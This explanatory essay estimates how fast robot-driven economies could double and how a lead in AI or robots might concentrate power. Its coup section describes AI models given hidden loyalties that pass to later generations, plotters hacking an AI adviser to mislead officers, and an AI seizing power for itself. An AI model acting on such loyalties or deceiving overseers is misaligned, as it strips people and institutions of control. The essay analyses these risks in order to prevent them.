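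Safety approval also takes time, because an 80-kilogram robot can injure someone by falling on them, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are usually limited to wrong text. Employers and regulators will want evidence from each kind of workplace, because a robot that has operated safely behind a factory fence may not be safe around children.

### Joints and gears

Every joint in a robot needs an actuator, which usually combines an electric motor, sensors and a set of gears called a reducer. A motor small enough to fit in a knee spins fast but with little force, so the reducer trades speed for force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute with nearly 100 times the turning force. The gears have to fit together precisely, because if a shoulder joint is loose by a tenth of a degree, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by more than a millimetre.

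A humanoid needs far more actuators than an industrial arm. An arm typically has about six joints, so the 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 needed around 3.6 million actuators. Ten million humanoids with 30 joints each would need 300 million, over 80 times as many. Unitree keeps its prices low partly by making its own motors, reducers and sensors, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

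China will require export licences for some of these parts from 29 December 2026. The rules cover integrated joints, some robot software, and legged and wheeled robots above weight limits of 65 to 80 kilograms, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). Small humanoids such as Unitree's cheapest model are exempt, so the rules on joints and software may affect foreign companies more, including Tesla, whose Optimus robot relies partly on Chinese suppliers. The official reason for the controls is that armed forces could use the items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

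China could use these licences to slow American robot makers, much as it has used its licences for rare earths. But Chinese motors and gears are easier to replace than Chinese rare earth refining. Binder points out that a humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and carmakers in many countries already make such parts by the million. New suppliers would still need a few years to reach that scale.

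### A robot that repays its cost in five months

In Forethought's rough research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply with today's physical technology if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

One estimate starts from an American manual worker's pay of about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours by running day and night. If expert control also doubled its productivity, it would do $240,000 of work a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.

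The robots could not really double that quickly, because their makers would also need new factories. Today's prices spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and each year's robots have to pay for whole new factories, at ten times the usual charge. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 is for the factory. If T is the doubling time in years, the robots break even when

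240,000 × T = 80,000 + 20,000 × (10 / T),

which gives a T of about 1.1 years. If half of the robot's price were for the factory, T would be about 1.5 years, and if all of it were, about 2. Haste also costs money. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years.

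Cheap AI labour could shorten the doubling time further. If half the cost of making a robot is human mental work, such as design and management, AI could do that work for very little. Davidson and Hadshar therefore halve the doubling time, to about a year or less. This slightly overstates the effect, because faster doubling raises the charge for factories. Halving every cost in the equation cuts the doubling time only from 1.1 years to 0.7. Over the full range of factory costs, the result is between 0.7 and 1.4 years, so "about a year" is a fair summary.

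A bigger problem is that a robot can do $240,000 of work only while tools and a workplace are available for it. A second robot at the same sewing machine adds almost nothing. If robots multiplied faster than everything else they work with, the value of each robot's work would fall.

### How fast factories can reproduce themselves

Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to their other method, which counts all the buildings and machines used in manufacturing. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, according to figures they credit to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. (Their note prints billions instead of trillions, which can't be right, since Anthropic alone takes in more than that in a quarter. The ratio is the same either way.) At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth.

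The doubling time differs somewhat from this payback time of 2.1 years. If new machines started making other machines immediately, the stock would double in ln(2) × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, doubling would take about 1.8 years. Construction delays would lengthen this further.

Davidson and Hadshar shorten the estimated doubling time from two years to one by assuming that very capable AI could cut it by a factor of two to four. They think that running factories at night would more than make up for the cost of labour, which the calculation leaves out. Both adjustments are plausible, but the factor of two to four is a guess. They are also inconsistent about the result, giving an initial doubling time of around a year in the main text but writing in an appendix that real doublings would probably take a few years at first.

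They expect output to rise even before robots can replace manual workers, because AI could watch workers through cameras and tell them what to do next. They estimate that this could double workers' productivity and triple that of firms, and that twice as many people might do manual work, which together would raise physical output about tenfold. This seems high, because the best firms often have better equipment as well as better plans, and making ten times as many goods would take far more materials and electricity than the world produces now.

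### Binder's estimate from the whole supply chain

Factories also depend on power stations, mines, railways and builders, none of which are in the $5.4 trillion. Suppose 100 machines can make 100 more in a year but need 50 generators to power them, each as hard to make as a machine. The machines alone could double in a year, but doubling the generators too means making 150 pieces of equipment, which takes a year and a half.

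Binder does a calculation of this kind for the entire American economy. The government publishes input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. Separate tables record the buildings and machines each industry has. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method from John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if it reinvests everything it makes. The tables cover 402 industries and date from 2017, the latest year available.

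The modeled economy doubles its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once Binder includes construction delays. Using tables for other rich countries produces similar doubling times. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of what the economy has to produce.

The speed comes mainly from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without more workers to run them, but if robots could do the work, owners could put nearly everything into expansion. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If growth scales with reinvestment, an economy that reinvested a fifth would take over four years to double.

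### Why the first doubling takes longer

An automated economy that doubles every year would still take several years to matter much, because it would start from almost nothing. Binder's technical companion, *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, models this with a new automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share of the existing economy's output each year. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If g is the new sector's growth rate, s the share of existing output invested in it, and v the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, then

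time to first doubling = ln(1 + g × v / s) / g.

The table assumes that each dollar of yearly output needs $3 of capital.

| Share of existing output invested | New sector doubles every year | New sector doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 10% | 4.4 years | 7.0 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |

Investing four times as much shortens the wait by only two to four years, because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own machines. In Binder's more detailed simulation, which has 71 sectors, the first doubling also takes several years. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, but electricity generation, which needs a lot of capital, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Even that may be optimistic, given how long developers now wait for transformers and turbines.

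Outside investment could speed up the early growth in robot numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if robots earned high returns, investors would move money in from the rest of the economy, and robots would multiply faster than their own earnings could fund. That would help only until robot makers ran out of parts and factory space.

### How far to trust a one-year doubling

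Both estimates are of how fast an economy could grow once AI and robots can do all the work of production. They don't estimate when that might be possible. Binder expects that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, and argues that the hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material and performed surgery through remote-controlled machines for decades, so machines can do delicate work under skilled control. But these machines do a small range of jobs, often slowly and at great expense, so they don't show that cheap robots could maintain a steelworks or wire a building.

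A few tasks might still require people. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them, so if one task in 20 still required people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The arithmetic is right, but those people would have to be able to learn the remaining task. If it were installing the machines that make advanced chips, a former cashier might need years of training. If output doubled every year, the share of workers needed for the task would rise from 5% to 80% in four years, and 40% of the workforce would have to move into it in the fourth year alone. If one task in five still required people, production could grow only fivefold, or a little over two doublings, before it ran short of workers.

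Binder's estimate is probably too slow because it freezes production methods at 2017 levels. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* relaxes this assumption by letting the economy run its plants harder, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and choose the cheapest method that American industry has used for each product since 1947. Doubling then takes four to eight months. But methods from different decades may not fit together, and construction delays matter more the faster the economy grows. Worse ores or a switch from fossil fuels to solar power would also lengthen the doubling time.

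Robots could also become cheaper to make as their makers gain experience, which would let their number grow faster. From studies of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. At that pace, any number of doublings would fit within six years. That is impossible, so the learning curve must flatten at some point, but studies of industries that grew much more slowly can't show where.

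A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* asked who would buy all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, so there would be plenty of demand at first. Further growth would need demand from new kinds of consumption, or from governments and companies that wanted more machines for their own purposes.

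Past growth has been much slower than these estimates. Davidson and Hadshar put the last doubling of the world's robots at six years, and at 2025's growth rate of 9% the next would take eight. Growth has been faster in China, which installs more robots than the rest of the world combined. Its stock doubled in three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That is still only a third of the estimated speed.

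These figures don't refute a one-year doubling, because robots have so far needed people to program them, install them and work alongside them. New products can also grow much faster for a while. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, and humanoid shipments should triple in 2026. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, to 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would still be fewer than the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. But a small industry can draw workers, parts and money from the rest of the economy, while the economy as a whole has no such outside source.

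A one-year doubling therefore seems possible under full automation but unproven, and the first few doublings would probably be slower.

### What a head start buys

If two countries start with the same industrial base and grow at the same rate, the one that starts first has

output ratio = 2^(head start / doubling time)

times as much output as the other.

| Doubling time | Six-month head start | One-year head start | Two-year head start |
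|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 years | 1.06 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Binder's figure that a two-year head start gives a country four times the production comes from the one-year row. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three or four months. At the same rate, a head start of that length would give a country about 19% to 26% more output than the other, if robots were the only difference between the two countries.

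The fourfold ratio would also take time to appear. In the model of the first doubling, with 10% of output invested and a one-year doubling time, the leader has 14% more output than the follower when the follower starts. The leader has about 1.9 times as much after three years and slightly less than four times as much after eight. The follower would therefore have several years to respond before the leader badly outproduced it.

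After that, the ratio stays at 4 as long as both countries grow at the same rate, even though the absolute gap doubles every year. But if the leader doubled every 12 months and the follower every 15, the ratio would reach 8 after five years and 16 after ten. If the follower instead doubled every 10 months, perhaps because it could buy the leader's latest robots or build power stations faster, it would catch up in ten years.

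The initial size of each country's industry matters just as much. A follower with four times the leader's capacity to make robots could start two years late and still catch up. China makes most of the world's humanoid robots and installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, so an American lead of a year or two in AI might not lead to one in robots.

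## What this means for the concentration of power

A lead in AI models or robots doesn't automatically let a country or company control others. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, that actor or group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and those people must have no meaningful way to contest or reverse the result. A company that grew very rich and then lost its lead wouldn't qualify.

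Economic size, military strength and political control are different things, though they often go together. In 1981, ten soldiers with little wealth or force of their own carried out a coup in Ghana. One kind of power can also turn into another. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation that helped European navies threaten countries they previously could not reach.

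### One country outgrows the rest

By Forethought's reasoning, a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, thinks a lead in AI could make up the difference. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (This works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world produces.)

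The lead that would be needed for this depends on how fast an automated economy doubles in size. In the table, a country with a quarter of world output starts growing first, and everyone else later grows at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Share of world output after a four-month head start | Head start needed for half | Head start needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 1.6 months | 4.8 months |
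| 6 months | 35% | 10 months | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 30% | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 2 years | 27% | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |

Followers currently trail the best public models by three or four months. A lead that short would do little to concentrate power unless production doubled every month or so. In practice, the leader would need a longer head start, because the first doublings would be slow and it would need chips, machines and magnets from the countries it was trying to outgrow.

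Davidson is least sure that the leader could stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets. That might protect a laboratory's methods, but it wouldn't stop a foreign company from buying a robot and taking it apart.

Members of a bloc of allies might also worry that some of them would later outgrow the others. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

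A leader might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly all of them.

### One company outgrows its rivals and regulators

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire about $400 trillion of physical capital, more than everyone else combined, before rivals caught up.

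Suppose it began with $1 trillion of factories and robots, slightly more than Anthropic has committed to spend in future, and had nine months. Its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

At Davidson's own estimate of one doubling a year, reaching $400 trillion would take 8.6 years. Davidson later added that much faster doubling becomes more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond human level. Even so, a factory now takes one to two years to build, so monthly doubling is the least believable part of this scenario. The monopoly is doubtful too, since the lead in models keeps passing from one developer to another.

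A government would have strong reasons to intervene before a company became this powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that antitrust cases often take years and that a monopoly can be legal in the United States. But governments can also act quickly, even against a company whose product they rely on. During a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*.

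A company could gain a lot of political power without outgrowing anyone. Segal notes that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing capacity in a dispute over tax or regulation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rose Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but where a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Political parties choose candidates using biased AI systems from large technology companies, and the candidates compete by offering voters bigger handouts. This scenario requires competing companies to have similar interests and voters either not to notice or not to mind, but it doesn't require a monopoly.

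### A small group seizes a state

Large undertakings have always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check on power in three main ways.

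A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. For example, a president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and the robots' developers might never decide what they should do if an order is illegal.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty. That generation would pass it on to the next, and eventually the armed forces might buy weapons controlled by descendants of those models. If the company was far ahead, perhaps nobody else would have AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty.

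Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They could use it to take over military robots that others had deployed, or secretly build their own.

A coup does not require a fully automated army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces can succeed if everyone else thinks they have already won. Davidson and colleagues imagine plotters hacking an AI system that advises officers and using it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. However, mature democracies have very rarely had coups, so Dahomey and Ghana are weak evidence about the United States.

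Most of these routes depend on armed forces giving AI control of weapons without adequate safeguards. Military purchasing is slow, which gives people time to object, but Hadshar cautions that an army with little experience of checking AI might delay for years and then rush during a crisis.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objected that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for the AI to keep power for itself. This risk might deter some plotters, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

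### Why four months can be enough for a coup

A coup can be over in days. The plotters need to be ahead only until they control the government, after which they can use its police, courts and laws to hold back their opponents. Economic dominance, by contrast, takes many doublings to build, and rivals can catch up at any point. With a one-year doubling time, a four-month head start raises a country's share of world output only from 25% to 30%.

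Four months could be a huge lead in capability if AI research sped up enough. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years. That much progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and making it in four months would be nine times the earlier pace. At the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, four months brings only eight months' worth of progress. The 40% is one researcher's judgement about a situation that has never occurred.

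A lead of a few months in hacking can already matter. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used theirs to find and fix software flaws, but someone with sole access could have exploited those flaws instead. Someone who can break into ordinary software is still far from being able to control an army.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* argues that a lead of a few months means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This is a good reason to doubt that a country could win a war with a slightly better model. The delay offers less protection against coups, since the plotters could take over systems the armed forces had already absorbed.

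The published lags are also a poor guide to the risk of a coup, because they compare developers with one another and a coup depends on the gap between the plotters and the people in their own country who could stop them. An open-weight model from China that is four months behind doesn't help a legislature much if the president has better AI and far more chips to run it on. A president whose robots obey only the president needs no technical lead, and the robots could have come from several equally good companies.

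### Capabilities spread and no one dominates

The short lags between developers are the best evidence that AI will not belong to one company or country. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* lists other reasons for hope. Automating AI research might not speed it up much, which would let followers catch up. Competition could keep giving the public better models, and AI could make it easier to find out what governments are doing and what voters want. People who hold power now would also resist losing it to a smaller group.

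Segal writes that smaller powers (the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states) want to control some part of the AI supply chain, and expect using AI widely to matter at least as much as inventing it. Jeffrey Ding's historical cases support that expectation. But Segal doubts that these powers could ever catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI starts rapidly improving itself.

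In this scenario, people need both a good model and the capacity to run it on a large scale. A country can download Kimi K3 for free and still lack the chips to serve its population. A ministry that can run a million AI workers has a big advantage over a newspaper that can run a hundred, even if both use the same model.

Power can also spread among companies without reaching the public. Ten AI companies might compete fiercely while most people lose their jobs and can no longer strike. Hadshar therefore worries about concentration even if AI progresses slowly and no company gets far ahead.

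### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments have always needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this is partly why governments answer to them. Binder compares citizens to horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate," because a government that got its money from automated industry and its security from machines could ignore its people, as some rulers with oil wealth already do.

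Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to keep much more of the money.

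Hadshar suggests that how much a government depends on one source of revenue may matter. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, which is a democracy, 70% in the Gulf states, which allow little representation, and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, which is run by a single family. AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue, which would make every country about as dependent on AI as Equatorial Guinea is on oil.

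However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and the Gulf monarchies and Equatorial Guinea's dictatorship also predated their oil money. These cases fit the view that oil preserves whatever government is already in place at least as well as they fit Hadshar's view. Ross's own 2015 review of the research concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which does not show that it destroys established democracies. The evidence therefore gives more reason to expect AI revenue to protect existing dictators than to expect it to end established democracies like Norway's.

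Oil states are an incomplete test, because their rulers still need people to protect them and run the government. If AI replaced those people too, rulers would be less constrained than any oil monarch has been. But if a few private companies earned the AI profits and paid most of the country's taxes, the government might answer to them instead of ruling alone.

Democracies don't hand out votes according to economic usefulness. Many people who don't work, such as pensioners, have full political rights, though those rights may be safer because pensioners live among workers who can strike. Workers also wouldn't lose their bargaining power all at once. If AI automates office work before manual work, manual workers may become more valuable for a time, and Hadshar hopes they could use that period to strengthen democratic institutions.

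### Misuse against concentration

Slowing the spread of AI keeps dangerous abilities away from terrorists, criminals and hostile governments, but it also favours those already ahead and makes it easier for one group to dominate. Wide access to a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous, whereas a model that can plan a coup is most dangerous when only one person has it.

Anthropic argues for slowing the spread of AI between countries. It wants democracies to lead, and warns that if China catches up, the best models could enable large-scale automated repression. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals fell behind, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Export controls on chips can weaken a foreign dictatorship, but they can also leave American companies and the American president with fewer outside rivals.

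Hadshar acknowledges that concentration could reduce some risks. A sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse its models. But competing to become that developer might make companies and governments take more risks, because they would expect the losers to be left with nothing.

### Sharing access with more than one group

Davidson and colleagues would give dangerous capabilities to several groups that can watch one another, rather than to one user or to everyone. They would choose the groups according to the capability.

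| Capability | Who would have access or oversight | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Several government bodies oversee it | The executive may control what the others see |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, others later | A defender could exploit a flaw instead of fixing it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | More people could leak or steal the methods |
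| Planning and strategy | Usually the public; otherwise all political parties, auditors and foreign governments | Plotters can use the same tools |

Giving hacking tools to defenders first is probably the most promising of these, because the restriction is temporary. Defenders get a few months to fix flaws, and wider access afterwards keeps the first users from gaining a lasting advantage. A head start works less well against pathogens, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than fixing software.

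Sharing AI with the legislature and courts as well as the president would make it harder for a president to act alone. It would help less if the president's party controlled the legislature, or if the legislature had too few chips and technical staff to make much use of it. Each additional group is also another target for spies. Davidson and colleagues accept some of that risk because they think limiting access to a single user would be worse.

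Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, but they need deep access to a model and its training data. Even if they get it, the company may redact key evidence from their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. Audits can also shift power instead of spreading it. Hadshar points out that government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder but a government coup easier.

Training AI to obey the law would restrain both, as long as the law was clear. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts might tell a military robot opposite things about what the law required. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want rules that stop any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, and want armed forces to buy from several suppliers. Using several suppliers could still fail as a safeguard if they had all used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

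Some American advisers have called for a single national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. It could protect its models better than several competing companies could, and it wouldn't have to race against domestic rivals. But nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work. Davidson and colleagues would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. If the government started one, they would want the legislature and courts to oversee it and several companies to sell access to its models.
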